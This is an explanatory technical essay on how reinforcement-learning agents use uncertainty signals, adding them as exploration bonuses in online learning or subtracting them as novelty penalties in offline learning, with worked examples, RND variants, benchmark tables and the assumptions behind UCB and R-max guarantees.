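# When novelty should attract an optimizing agent and when it should repel it

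## One uncertainty signal, two opposite uses

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. It tries some actions often and others rarely or never, so its estimates are good in some places and poor in others. Many algorithms therefore compute a number that is high where the program has little relevant experience and low where it has much. Some methods add this number to an action's estimated value, which draws the program toward the unfamiliar, while others subtract it, which keeps the program close to what it knows. Both practices have mathematical guarantees, each under its own conditions. It is hard to say which conditions call for adding and which for subtracting, especially where a mistake is irreversible or the reward only approximates what people want.

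### Basic terms

The *agent* is the learner and decision-maker. At each step it observes a *state*, the situation it is in, and chooses an *action*. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the examples of a robot that reads its sensors and issues a motor command, and a program that reads a patient's vital signs and selects a treatment. The agent then receives a *reward*, a single number that scores the step, and moves to a new state. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

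The *value* of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Sacrificing a piece in chess brings an immediate loss but can still have a high value. The agent has only estimates of the true values, and their quality depends on what it has tried.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *online* from *offline* learning. In online learning, the agent gathers data by acting and uses earlier results to choose what to try next. In offline learning, it must produce a policy from a fixed record of past decisions, such as a hospital's treatment records, without trying anything. Offline learning therefore depends critically on *coverage*, meaning how well the record represents the situations and actions that a given policy would meet.

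During *training*, data still change the policy. During *deployment*, the agent does real tasks, usually with little or no further training. An agent can train online in a simulator and then drive a real car with a frozen policy, so online learning does not imply learning during deployment.

There are also two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the world. A fair die's next roll is just as unpredictable after a million rolls as it was before the first. *Epistemic* uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the odds of a die that may be loaded. Enough rolls would reveal those odds. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, explains that an observer who knew the exact probabilities would have no epistemic uncertainty left, even if several outcomes remained possible. Designers generally want the agent's signal to capture epistemic uncertainty because experience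 can reduce it.

The boundary is less firm than these definitions suggest. Measuring one more feature can make apparent randomness predictable, and *Position* (2025), on uncertainty in language-model agents, argues that the boundary depends on the definitions and the class of models allowed. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) challenges the usual definition, arguing that some ignorance remains however much data a system collects in the setting where it operates, but that a single sample from elsewhere would remove it. A bonus for that kind of ignorance could repeatedly send an agent to places where it learns nothing.

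### The common form

Both practices fit one formula:

score = estimated value + λ × u

The agent scores each action by adding λu to its estimated value, where u is the *uncertainty signal* and λ is the *novelty weight*, then takes the action with the highest score. A positive λ makes the added term an *exploration bonus*. This amounts to *optimism*, acting as if each uncertain value lay near the top of its plausible range. A negative λ makes the term a *novelty penalty*, which some papers call "anti-exploration". This amounts to *pessimism*, acting as if each uncertain value lay near the bottom of its range. Some papers put the minus sign in the formula instead of in λ. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), for instance, writes the pessimistic score as the estimate minus λ times the uncertainty, so a larger λ there means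 more caution.

Suppose an agent has three actions and has tried each a different number of times, n. Let u = 1/√n, the standard error of the average of n independent outcomes, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Action | Average reward | Trials (n) | u | Score, λ = +1 | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | **0.50** |
| B | 0.50 | 4 | 0.50 | **1.00** | 0.50 | 0.00 |
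| C | 0.65 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.85 | **0.65** | 0.45 |

With λ = +1 the agent picks B, the action with the worst average, because B has only four trials and could be much better than its average suggests. With λ = 0 it ignores uncertainty and picks C. With λ = −1 it picks A, whose average is lower than C's but comes from four times as many trials. The data are the same in every column. The size of λ also matters, since the agent picks C for any λ between −0.5 and +0.5.

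The sign of λ also affects the agent's later choices. Suppose λ stays at +1 and B keeps averaging 0.50. After five more trials, B's u has dropped to 0.33 and its score to 0.83, just under C's 0.85, so the agent moves on to C. Its optimism has led it to accept a few mediocre rewards. With λ = −1, the agent stays with A as long as A's average holds up. It never returns to B, so it would not find out if B's true average were 0.90.

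Theorists analyse a problem close to this example. Chen and colleagues study how to choose among actions with noisy rewards in both settings. For online learning, they add √(2 log(T²/δ)/n) to each action's average, where T is the number of rounds and δ is a small permitted probability of error. For a fixed dataset, they subtract √(2 log(4K/δ)/n), where K is the number of actions. The two terms differ only inside the logarithm. The first method is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, and the second is the lower confidence bound (LCB) algorithm.

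### Novelty, surprise and uncertainty

Calling λ a novelty weight and u an uncertainty signal already conflates novelty with uncertainty, and the literature often conflates them with surprise too. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, argue that novelty and surprise should be kept separate. In their account, something is novel if it resembles nothing in memory, and surprising if it contradicts a prediction. A familiar car door can surprise a driver who finds it still locked after pressing the unlock button. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, give an example of novelty without surprise. A kitchen without its fridge is novel, but it does not surprise someone who knew the fridge was going away for repair.

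Uncertainty is different from both novelty and surprise. A commuter can walk past the same shop for years, until it is neither novel nor surprising, and still not know what it sells.

Xu and colleagues also formalize the difference between novelty and surprise. They compute a state's novelty from its share of all the agent's state visits so far, so a state grows more novel while the agent visits others. Their measure of surprise applies to a single step, and is high when the agent's world model gave a low probability to reaching the next state from the previous one by the action taken.

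In the three-action example, one count indicates both novelty and uncertainty, since B's few trials make it novel and its average unreliable. Novelty and uncertainty no longer coincide when experience carries over from one case to another. For example, a new stretch of motorway is novel to a driver who has little doubt about how to drive on it. In large problems, exact counts are useless because almost every state is new in some detail, so designers use substitutes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) divides exploration bonuses into those that count visits, exactly or approximately, and those that train a model to predict something and treat a large error as a sign of unfamiliarity. The second kind uses a quantity much like surprise as a substitute for novelty.

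Low estimated probability is another common substitute for novelty. Barto and colleagues accept that it may work well in machine learning, but they think it is a poor account of novelty because an event that happened once, long ago, may be very improbable and still vivid in memory. The choice of substitute also affects behaviour. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report from earlier machine-learning research that artificial agents that seek information gain eventually lose interest in a source of pure randomness, whereas agents that seek novelty or surprise remain attracted to it.

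### Where the two signs came from

The optimism principle came from statistics. In 1933 William Thompson formulated the problem now called the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates and must decide which to play. Herbert Robbins later popularized the problem and the idea of *regret*, the reward lost over time compared with a benchmark, here always playing the best machine. Chen and colleagues credit the optimism principle to a 1985 paper by Tze Leung Lai and Robbins, which ranks each machine by its estimated payout plus the uncertainty of that estimate.

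Curiosity has a separate origin in the study of children and animals. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, traces it to psychologists such as Daniel Berlyne, who wrote in 1960 of intermediate novelty, the idea that people are most interested in things just beyond what they already know. Attraction to the unfamiliar therefore had an upper limit from the start, whereas a plain bonus on u has none. In machine learning, Oudeyer finds exploration bonuses as early as 1978, and in 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improving its predictions.

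This second tradition dealt with a somewhat different problem, rewards that an agent almost never finds by chance. Oudeyer describes a humanoid robot that had to move a ball it couldn't reach. It could do this only by using a joystick to make a toy crane push the ball, so nearly every random arm movement earned no reward. The experimenters let the robot set its own goals and spend time on those where it was improving fastest. It played with its hand, then the joystick, then the crane, and within a few hours it could move the ball. The signal was learning progress, which is related to novelty and fades when there is nothing left to learn.

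Subtracting the uncertainty signal to penalize unfamiliar actions is the newer use. Learning from stored data goes back more than two decades, but most of the work on these penalties dates from 2019 or later, when the field revived under the name offline reinforcement learning. Rezaeifar and colleagues made the link to curiosity explicit by taking an exploration bonus and reversing its sign. They call online learning "self-correcting" because an agent that overrates an action will try it and see the real result. An agent learning only from a fixed dataset has no such check.

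The sign of the weight on uncertainty can change within one agent. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent whose weight is initially shifted toward optimism so that it explores early in training. This shift then decays.

### What could settle the sign

This matters for AI safety because developers train systems by having them try things, then deploy them where some failed attempts do serious harm. A failed attempt in a simulator only wastes computing time. Steier points out that most research measures regret, which suits settings that can tolerate occasional mistakes. But a clinical trial cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment while an algorithm converges, and an autonomous vehicle's controller must work reliably from the start. The issue also extends to large language models. Chen and colleagues note that reinforcement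 learning has become a standard way to fine-tune them, with rewards from human feedback or automatic checks of the answer. The formula does not adjust the weight λ when training ends, so a value that suited the simulator can be wrong on the road even when u is perfectly accurate.

Whether to add or subtract u depends first on whether an agent that overrates an action will try it, see the result and revise the estimate, or whether the error will go straight into the policy that people use. Learning from fixed data does not by itself determine the sign. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, pessimism does better when the data often include good actions, and optimism may have the advantage when they rarely do.

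A correction is of little use to an agent that can no longer act on it. It therefore matters whether the agent, or anyone else, can undo the harm from a bad trial, or whether the trial could lead into a *trap*, a situation with poor prospects and no way to recover.

How an agent should treat novelty also depends on whether its reward specifies what people want or comes from a *reward model*, a learned stand-in for their wishes that may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. With a reward model, a high score for a strange new action may reflect the model's error rather than what people want.

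Whether action B is worth trying also depends on how long the agent can use what it learns. The immediate downside of trying B is the same whether ten thousand similar choices lie ahead or none, but with more choices ahead, the agent has more chances to make up for it.

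## How an agent measures novelty, and how the measure fails

In the three-action example, u came from an exact count of trials. Larger problems require substitutes for that count, and each substitute fails in different situations. Some failures that barely matter to an agent that seeks novelty can ruin one that avoids it.

### Counts and pseudo-counts

The simplest novelty signal is 1/√n, or sometimes 1/n, where n is the number of times the agent has encountered a state or a state-action pair. But a table of counts doesn't account for similarity between states, so in a video game, changing one pixel creates a new state with a count of zero.

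*Pseudo-counts*, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2016, get round this with a density model, a program that assigns each observation a probability based on past observations. The agent reads off the probability ρ of an observation, trains the model on that observation once more, and reads off the new probability ρ′. If the model were a simple ledger with N entries for this observation out of n in all, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

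N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

An observation whose probability rises from 1% to 1.98% has a pseudo-count of about 1, while one whose probability rises from 10% to 10.89% has a pseudo-count of about 10. The agent then uses 1/√N as before, with the pseudo-count as N. A new image that resembles many old ones gets a high pseudo-count although it has never occurred, so the pseudo-count's accuracy depends on how well the model measures resemblance. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, note that accurate density estimates need many samples. Pseudo-counts are therefore least reliable in rarely visited regions, where the agent most needs them.

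### Errors in predicting the world

A second approach uses a *world model*, a network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. After each action, the agent uses the squared error of the prediction as u. This error shrinks with practice. Some versions compare compressed descriptions of the predicted and actual observations instead of raw pixels, keeping mainly the features that the agent's actions can affect.

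*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda et al., 2018) lists four reasons why a prediction error can be high. The model may have trained on too few similar examples. The outcome may be random. The model may lack necessary information or be too simple to fit the world. Training may also have failed to find the best fit that the model allows. An exploration bonus should reward only the lack of examples, but the error is a single number, so the agent cannot tell from the error alone which cause produced it.

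### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues' own method, *random network distillation* (RND), instead trains one network, the *predictor*, to reproduce the output of another, the *target*. Both networks take the same observation as input. The target has random weights that never change, so it turns each observation into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The predictor trains on the agent's past observations, and the signal u is the squared distance between the two outputs. Because the target is deterministic and the predictor has the capacity to imitate it, RND removes two of the four causes of error.

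To check that the error tracks experience, they trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. The more images of the second digit it trained on, the lower its error on new images of that digit. Ordinary training in this test did not generalize well enough to recover the target network exactly, as a perfect learner could. If it had, nothing would look novel anymore.

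They then tried RND on Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game in which rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart. An agent that received only the RND bonus, without the game score, consistently found more than half of the rooms. With bonus and score combined, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. The bonus spiked when the agent picked up an object or got past a difficult obstacle. It also spiked when the agent lost a life, because dying was unfamiliar too and the bonus doesn't measure whether an event is good or bad.

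The scale of RND's bonus varies between environments and during training, so Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of its spread. They also standardize the inputs, since the frozen random network cannot adapt to them and might otherwise give nearly the same output for every input.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Given a state and an action, each member predicts the next state or the action's value, and u is the variance of their predictions. Training brings these predictions closer together where data are plentiful, but the members' initial differences persist elsewhere. This method requires training and running many networks instead of one.

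*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that RND and ensembles give equivalent novelty signals in the idealized case where all the networks share an architecture and are infinitely wide. Half the average squared error of an RND model with K outputs then has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. With a specially constructed target, the RND errors instead match the spread of an exact Bayesian posterior, the textbook standard for uncertainty. In small experiments, the gap between the two signals shrank as the networks got wider.

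The proof gives RND a justification it had lacked, but the theory doesn't account for real networks being finite and learning their own features. The formula for the ensemble's variance contains the training inputs but not the answers the networks learned for them. In this limit, both signals depend only on where the data lie, so an input that is hard to predict gets the same u as an easy one with the same neighbours.

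Designers must also decide whether to add the novelty bonus to the reward or to the value. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) observe in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that when the bonus is added to the reward, the agent has to take an action and collect the bonus before the action's value goes up, so the bonus doesn't draw it to actions it has never tried. They add the bonus to the value instead. Their agent keeps several random value functions and, for each, works out the artificial rewards that would make it correct. It trains other networks to learn these functions from the artificial rewards, and u is the largest of their errors. This error is high for untried actions from the start, and it can fall to zero because the right answers are known and the networks can represent them.

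### The noisy TV

Suppose a maze contains a television showing random static. An agent that earns a bonus for prediction errors can watch it indefinitely, because it never learns to predict the next frame. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) models the next observation as the sum of a part determined by the state and action and a noise term unrelated to either. As the noise grows, it accounts for most of the prediction error and therefore most of the bonus.

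If a screen shows 0 or 1 with equal chance, the best prediction is 0.5, which always has a squared error of 0.25. An agent that predicts the average of the n screens it has watched has an expected squared error of 0.25 × (1 + 1/n). After a hundred screens this is 0.2525, of which only 0.0025 comes from the agent's ignorance of the true average. A bonus based on the whole error therefore persists, while one based only on the agent's ignorance shrinks almost to zero. *Information gain*, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works, also shrinks toward zero.

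Information gain takes a lot of computation for large networks, so Hou and colleagues approximate it with learning progress, which they measure as how much the world model's latest update reduced its error. One network predicts the next observation. A second predicts how large the error would have been before the update. The bonus is the log of this predicted old error minus the log of the actual new error. When the agent watches static, the two errors are about equal, so the bonus disappears. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of it.

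One experiment compared novelty signals in a simulated task with a car in a valley. Each agent's score was the share of 100 regions it visited, where each region covered a range of positions and speeds. In a noisy version of the task, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

| Signal used as a bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
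|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| World-model error on learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

World-model error failed as a novelty measure under noise, as expected. Learning progress did best under noise, but with five runs per method, its lead over the ensemble is within the spread of the results. Without noise, the ensemble explored more than learning progress did.

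RND's target contains no randomness, which protects it against a coin toss, because both outcomes soon become familiar. Its drop occurs with random numbers or static, which make every observation a new input. The predictor's error then stays high until it has learned to imitate the target across the whole range of noise. An ensemble has a similar delay, because its members need many samples before they settle on the same average.

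### Why a penalty needs a better signal

Noise distorts a penalty differently. Suppose a dataset holds 100 trials of action A, whose outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and four trials of action B, whose outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5. By the same formula as for the screen, the expected squared prediction error is 1.01 for A and about 0.31 for B. The squared uncertainty about each action's average is 0.01 for A and about 0.06 for B. A penalty on prediction error is therefore about three times as large for A, even though A has been tested far more. The agent avoids variable outcomes when it should avoid unknown ones, which can push it toward the less tested action.

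A more basic problem with using a world model's prediction error as a penalty is that the agent can compute it only after seeing the outcome, and a fixed dataset contains no outcomes for actions that nobody took. Learning progress, the best remedy for the noisy TV, has the same limitation. A penalty needs a signal that the agent can compute before acting, such as a count, ensemble disagreement, or a version of RND that takes the proposed action as an input. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a signal, setting u to the largest standard deviation that any member of an ensemble of world models predicts. But each member's predicted standard deviation also includes randomness in the world, so u still doesn't fully separate A from B.

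The two uses also differ in what happens after a mistake. A bonus that is too high normally corrects itself once the agent investigates, and the noisy TV is harmful because it prevents that correction. A bonus that is too low can leave a good action untried, which reduces reward but does not make the agent rely on a bad action.

If the penalty on an unfamiliar action is too low, the action keeps its inflated value estimate, and no visit corrects it. Such errors matter more than their frequency suggests, because the optimizer picks the highest-scoring of many candidates. Suppose the penalty has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of missing each overvalued action. With a thousand such actions, the chance that it misses at least one is about 63%, and the optimizer will tend to pick one it missed. A bonus with the same error rate would only occasionally send the agent on a wasted visit.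 A penalty therefore has to be accurate on the actions that look best, not just on average.

### Random network distillation as a penalty

Researchers have switched RND from a bonus to a penalty, with conflicting results at first. Rezaeifar and colleagues reversed the sign of exploration bonuses in 2021, and RND was the natural candidate. They trained it on state-action pairs recorded from a simulated two-legged walker. Then they kept the states and replaced the recorded actions with random ones, actions shuffled from elsewhere in the data, or the originals plus noise. A useful penalty would be low for the recorded actions and high for the substitutes, but RND gave nearly the same values for all of them.

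They suggested that RND depends on images because even random networks extract meaningful features from them, and used a variational autoencoder instead. This network compresses each action, given the state, into a few numbers and then reconstructs the action from them. The reconstruction error clearly separated recorded actions from the substitutes, and they used it as their penalty.

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* and got the opposite result. RND distinguished recorded actions from altered ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks did. The one difference they found in the earlier code was that its predictor had two fewer layers than its target, so it may have been unable to fit even the familiar data. They could not confirm that this caused the different results because the 2021 paper does not list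 its final RND settings.

Yet RND still made a poor penalty. Nikulin and colleagues suspected the *actor*, the network that chooses actions and is adjusted step by step toward higher scores. To isolate the problem, they removed the value estimates and trained the actor only to minimize the penalty. It should have learned to copy the recorded actions, where the penalty is lowest. With the usual design, in which the target network receives state and action joined into one list, the penalty stayed far too high, and the actor sometimes drifted further from the data. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, they plotted the direction in which the penalty pushed the actor. The directions were erratic except close to the recorded actions.

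To fix this, they changed how the target network combines its inputs. The network processes the action first. Near the end, the state sets a multiplier and an offset for each internal feature h, turning it into γ(s)h + β(s). This technique is called feature-wise linear modulation. In the toy problem, the directions now pointed smoothly to the recorded action from everywhere. The predictor's design also mattered. Across six datasets, a predictor that multiplies state and action features together averaged 99.9 points, against 89.6 for one that joins them in a list.

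They also found that a predictor larger than the target sometimes imitated it too well on unfamiliar inputs, which made the penalty too low. Burda and colleagues had looked for this failure on images of digits and not found it. A penalty can also fail when u does separate the familiar from the unfamiliar, if the optimizer cannot follow it back to the familiar. A bonus is easier to follow, because any route to somewhere new will do.

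Yang and colleagues wanted one signal for both purposes, and they saw two problems with RND. Before training, its values depend on the random weights, so they differ between states for no good reason. After long training, the values no longer reflect how often each state occurred. Their *distributional RND* uses several fixed random targets, ten in the experiments. Each time an input x occurs, the algorithm picks one target at random and trains the predictor toward that target's output. Because the target keeps changing, the predictor can never match it. The best it can do after n occurrences is output the average of the n values it was given, and the spread of such an average can be used to estimate n.

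Let μ be the mean of the targets' outputs for x, B the mean of their squares, and f the predictor's output. An average of n random draws has an expected square of μ² + (B − μ²)/n. It follows that

(f² − μ²) / (B − μ²)

equals 1/n on average, and its square root estimates the familiar 1/√n without any table of counts. If half the targets output +1 and half −1, for example, then μ = 0, B = 1 and the estimate is simply f². After one occurrence f is +1 or −1, and the estimate is 1. After four, f² averages 1/4.

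The estimate is right on average, but it can be far off when n is small. In the same example, four draws cancel exactly with probability 3/8, which makes the estimate zero, as if the input were perfectly familiar. Using many outputs per network reduces the problem. Yang and colleagues also add a second term, the squared distance between f and μ, which they find more dependable for rare inputs. The derivation assumes a separate, exact average for every input, but a network that shares its weights across inputs only approximates this.

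The signal b enters learning in two ways. When the agent learns online, it adjusts its value estimate toward

reward + λb(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where Q is the estimated value, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ discounts the future. From a fixed dataset, the goal becomes

reward + γ E[Q(s′, a′) − λb(s′, a′)]

where E averages over the actions that the policy might take next. The penalty applies to the next action because the current one comes from the data and is already familiar. Online, b depends on the state alone, and offline on state and action together.

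With distributional RND as a bonus, an agent learned Montezuma's Revenge faster than with plain RND and reached higher scores, averaged over five runs. Yang and colleagues also tested it as a penalty on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The locomotion tasks involve running or hopping. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. All the methods in the table build on the same learning algorithm, soft actor-critic.

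| Penalty | Locomotion average | AntMaze average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| RND, as reported by Nikulin and colleagues | 85.2 | 76.6 |
| RND, as quoted by Yang and colleagues | 82.6 | 60.9 |
| Distributional RND | 86.0 | 76.0 |

The gap between no penalty and any of the others is very large. Whether the distributional version improves on plain RND depends on which scores one uses for plain RND. Yang and colleagues took theirs from a later paper by Tarasov and colleagues (2023), and the distributional version beats those by 15 points on AntMaze. If one uses the scores that Nikulin and colleagues reported themselves, the two methods score almost the same. A method called ReBRAC scored 76.8 on AntMaze with no novelty signal, only a penalty on distance from the recorded actions.

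### Calibration

Yang and colleagues used the same signal in both roles but weighted it differently. They left λ at 1 online but set it separately for each dataset offline, where the weight in the actor's training ranged from 0.05 to 15. If u had the same meaning across tasks, one weight could work for many of them. Finding the right weight by running the resulting policies would require trials that offline learning has to do without.

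*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) tries to put ensemble disagreement on a common scale. The method holds out part of the dataset and measures the gap between each held-out state's estimated value and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It then divides the disagreement by the threshold that a chosen share of these errors fall below. When the result is above 1, the ensemble members disagree by more than the typical size of their errors, and the algorithm becomes more cautious in that state.

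On one dataset from a hopping robot, removing this rescaling cut the score from 59.3 to 16.1. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison used a single random seed and the full method scored 101.6 on the same data in the main results. The same experiments showed that a fixed weight transfers poorly between tasks. A penalty weight of 1.0 scored 77.4 on a walking task and 13.7 on the hopping data, while a weight of zero scored 82.5 and 58.1. Even with rescaling, Upadhyay still chose this weight separately for each task.

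The rescaling applies one factor to the whole dataset, so it does not guarantee that u is right in any particular state. It also brings noise back into the measure, because the measured errors include any randomness in the outcomes. This randomness raises the threshold, lowers u and makes the agent less cautious. The held-out cases come from the same recordings as the rest of the data, so they cannot show how the signal behaves on actions that nobody recorded. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off* acknowledges the same limit for world models, whose predicted uncertainty may not match the real dynamics outside the data.

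A signal on the right scale can still measure the wrong kind of unfamiliarity. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a language model write up to 512 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems and used a reward model to pick one. With so many candidates, the reward model tended to choose strange answers that it overrated, and accuracy was 71.2%. Subtracting a standard RND penalty raised accuracy to 74.9% at best. Replacing the random target with an internal layer of the reward model, so that the predictor learned to reproduce how the reward model represents typical answers, raised it to 81.0%. A random network responds to many differences between answers that have no bearing on the score. The reward model's own features better indicate whether an answer is unlike those it can judge reliably.

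## When novelty should attract: mistakes that the agent can correct

An agent that learns online soon corrects its estimate of an action it overrates, but it may never correct its estimate of one it underrates, such as action B under λ = −1. Under *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, the agent therefore overrates actions on which it has little data, because further experience will correct that error.

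### Why an optimistic choice either pays or teaches

The best-known optimistic rule is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. At round t, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried that action and every reward lies between 0 and 1. In the common form, u is 1/√n and λ is √(2 ln t), so the weight rises slowly, from 3.0 at round 100 to 4.3 at round 10,000. An action's bonus falls each time the agent tries it and creeps up while the agent does other things. A run of bad luck therefore cannot rule an action out for good.

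The bonus is large enough that an action's true mean rarely exceeds its score. If the best action has a true mean of μ*, its score is almost always at least μ*, and so is the score of the action the agent picks, because the agent picks the highest score. Either the chosen action has a true mean close to μ*, or a large bonus is raising its score. Each new try shrinks that bonus, so the score won't stay high for long in the second case.

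This argument also limits how often the agent can pick a worse action. Suppose an action's true mean is Δ below the best. As long as both averages are within one bonus of the truth, the best action scores at least μ*, and the worse one scores at most μ* − Δ plus twice its bonus. The worse action can then win only while its bonus is at least Δ/2. Over T rounds, this means

√(2 ln T / n) ≥ Δ/2, or n ≤ 8 ln T / Δ²

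An average can also differ from the true mean by more than its bonus, but for any given action and number of tries, the probability of this in round t is at most 1/t⁴. Together, these cases add at most about 4.3 tries to the expected total.

For Δ = 0.2 and T = 10,000, ln T is 9.21 and the limit is 8 × 9.21 / 0.04, or about 1,840 tries. The agent loses about 370 in reward on these tries, compared with 2,000 if it had settled on the worse action from the start. With a million rounds, the limit rises only to about 2,760 tries.

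The agent may need far fewer tries than this. Lai and Robbins proved a lower limit that no good method can beat in the long run, and in this example it is at most about 115 tries. Auer and colleagues give a more complicated rule that comes close to that limit. Methods other than optimism also work. In Auer and colleagues' experiments, an agent that usually took the best-looking action and occasionally a random one did best in almost every case, provided that it explored less over time, at a rate they tuned for each problem. With a badly chosen rate, its performance fell quickly. It also wasted tries when there were many poor actions, because it chose among them at random.

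### Planning toward distant unknowns

Random exploration does much worse when an agent has to make a sequence of decisions. If reaching a reward takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, an agent choosing at random will reach it about once in a million attempts. The agent needs to plan a route to unfamiliar places. A bonus on the next action alone won't make it do so, because the first steps of the route may already be familiar.

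*R-max*, an algorithm from Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), builds optimism into the agent's model of the world. The model has an entry for every action in every state, and each entry starts out marked "unknown". The agent assumes that an unknown action gives the maximum possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that keeps giving it. It computes the best plan for the next T steps under these assumptions, follows the plan and records what happens. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it marks that entry "known" and replaces the assumption with the frequencies it observed.

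The proof resembles the one for UCB1. If the current plan is unlikely to reach an unknown entry, it stays where the model is accurate, so the agent earns about what the model predicts. That prediction is roughly at least as high as the true optimum, because the model errs only by overestimating reward. If the plan is likely to reach an unknown entry, the agent will soon learn something, and the number of entries is limited. With high probability, the agent therefore comes close to the best achievable average reward after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. But the constants are enormous. With ten states, a ten-step plan, a maximum reward of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula requires 64 billion visits before an entry counts as known. The theorem explains why optimism scales better than random choice, but it is little help in estimating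 how long a real agent needs.

Later algorithms use graded bonuses instead of a sharp line between known and unknown. UCB-VI, which Chen and colleagues analyse, divides learning into episodes with a fixed number of steps. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step, adding a bonus to the estimated value of every action and including the total in the values of the states that lead there. The estimated value of a familiar first step therefore includes bonuses from later steps. If the agent discounts the future by 1% per step, a bonus of 1 in an unfamiliar state ten steps away adds about 0.90 to the estimated value of the first step towards it.

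Adding up bonuses along a route can exaggerate the uncertainty. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, compare an action that leads to one reward of variance σ² with one that leads to a chain of H independent rewards, each of variance σ²/H. After n tries of each action, the two totals are equally uncertain, with a standard error of σ/√n. But an agent that adds a bonus for the standard error at each step gives the chain a total bonus of σ√(H/n), which is √H times the correct value. If the chain has ten steps, the agent has to try it ten times as often as the single-reward action before the two bonuses are equal.

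Their remedy is to add variances instead, since the variances of independent errors do add up. The uncertainty U of an action is its local uncertainty ν plus the average uncertainty of what comes next:

U(s, a) = ν(s, a) + E[U(s′, a′)]

The agent takes the square root only at the end, when it compares actions. O'Donoghue and colleagues added this method to a standard game-playing agent in place of random exploration, and scores improved on 51 of 57 Atari games. Their agent draws a new weight λ for each action from a normal distribution centred on zero, rather than using a fixed positive weight, so about half the draws are negative. The agent still tries uncertain actions, because their scores vary the most and are sometimes the highest.

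### What the proofs take for granted

The UCB1 guarantee depends on bounded losses. With rewards between 0 and 1, a single bad try can lose at most 1. If rewards ranged from −99 to 1, the bonus would have to be 100 times larger to remain valid, and the limit on tries would grow by a factor of 10,000. For the same gap of 0.2 over 10,000 rounds, the limit would be 18 million tries of the worse action, far more than the number of rounds. R-max similarly requires knowing the maximum reward in advance, although Brafman and Tennenholtz believed that this requirement could be removed.

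The agent must also be able to get back to where it was. A gambler faces the same machines in every round whatever happened in the last one, and UCB-VI starts a new episode after H steps. R-max has no resets. Brafman and Tennenholtz give the example of a starting state where every action but one leads to a state of very low value. A learner with no prior knowledge can learn which action is right only by returning to the starting state many times. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore judge a policy by what it achieves from the worst starting state, and consider their results mainly interesting where every state can be reached from every other. If the world contains a trap, the worst starting state is inside it, so the agent is guaranteed little more than doing well there.

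Finally, the agent needs enough time to use what it learns. With Δ = 0.2 and only 1,000 rounds, the limit is about 1,380 tries, which is uninformative because it exceeds the number of rounds. With a million rounds, exploring up to the limit takes less than 0.3% of the agent's time. The payoffs must also stay the same, or what the agent has learned will go out of date.

### Sparse rewards

Bonuses make the most difference where rewards are so rare that an agent without a bonus has nothing to learn from. In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) trained agents to cross a series of rooms with walls of lava. Touching the lava ended the episode, and only reaching the goal earned a reward. Without a bonus, the agents scored close to zero.

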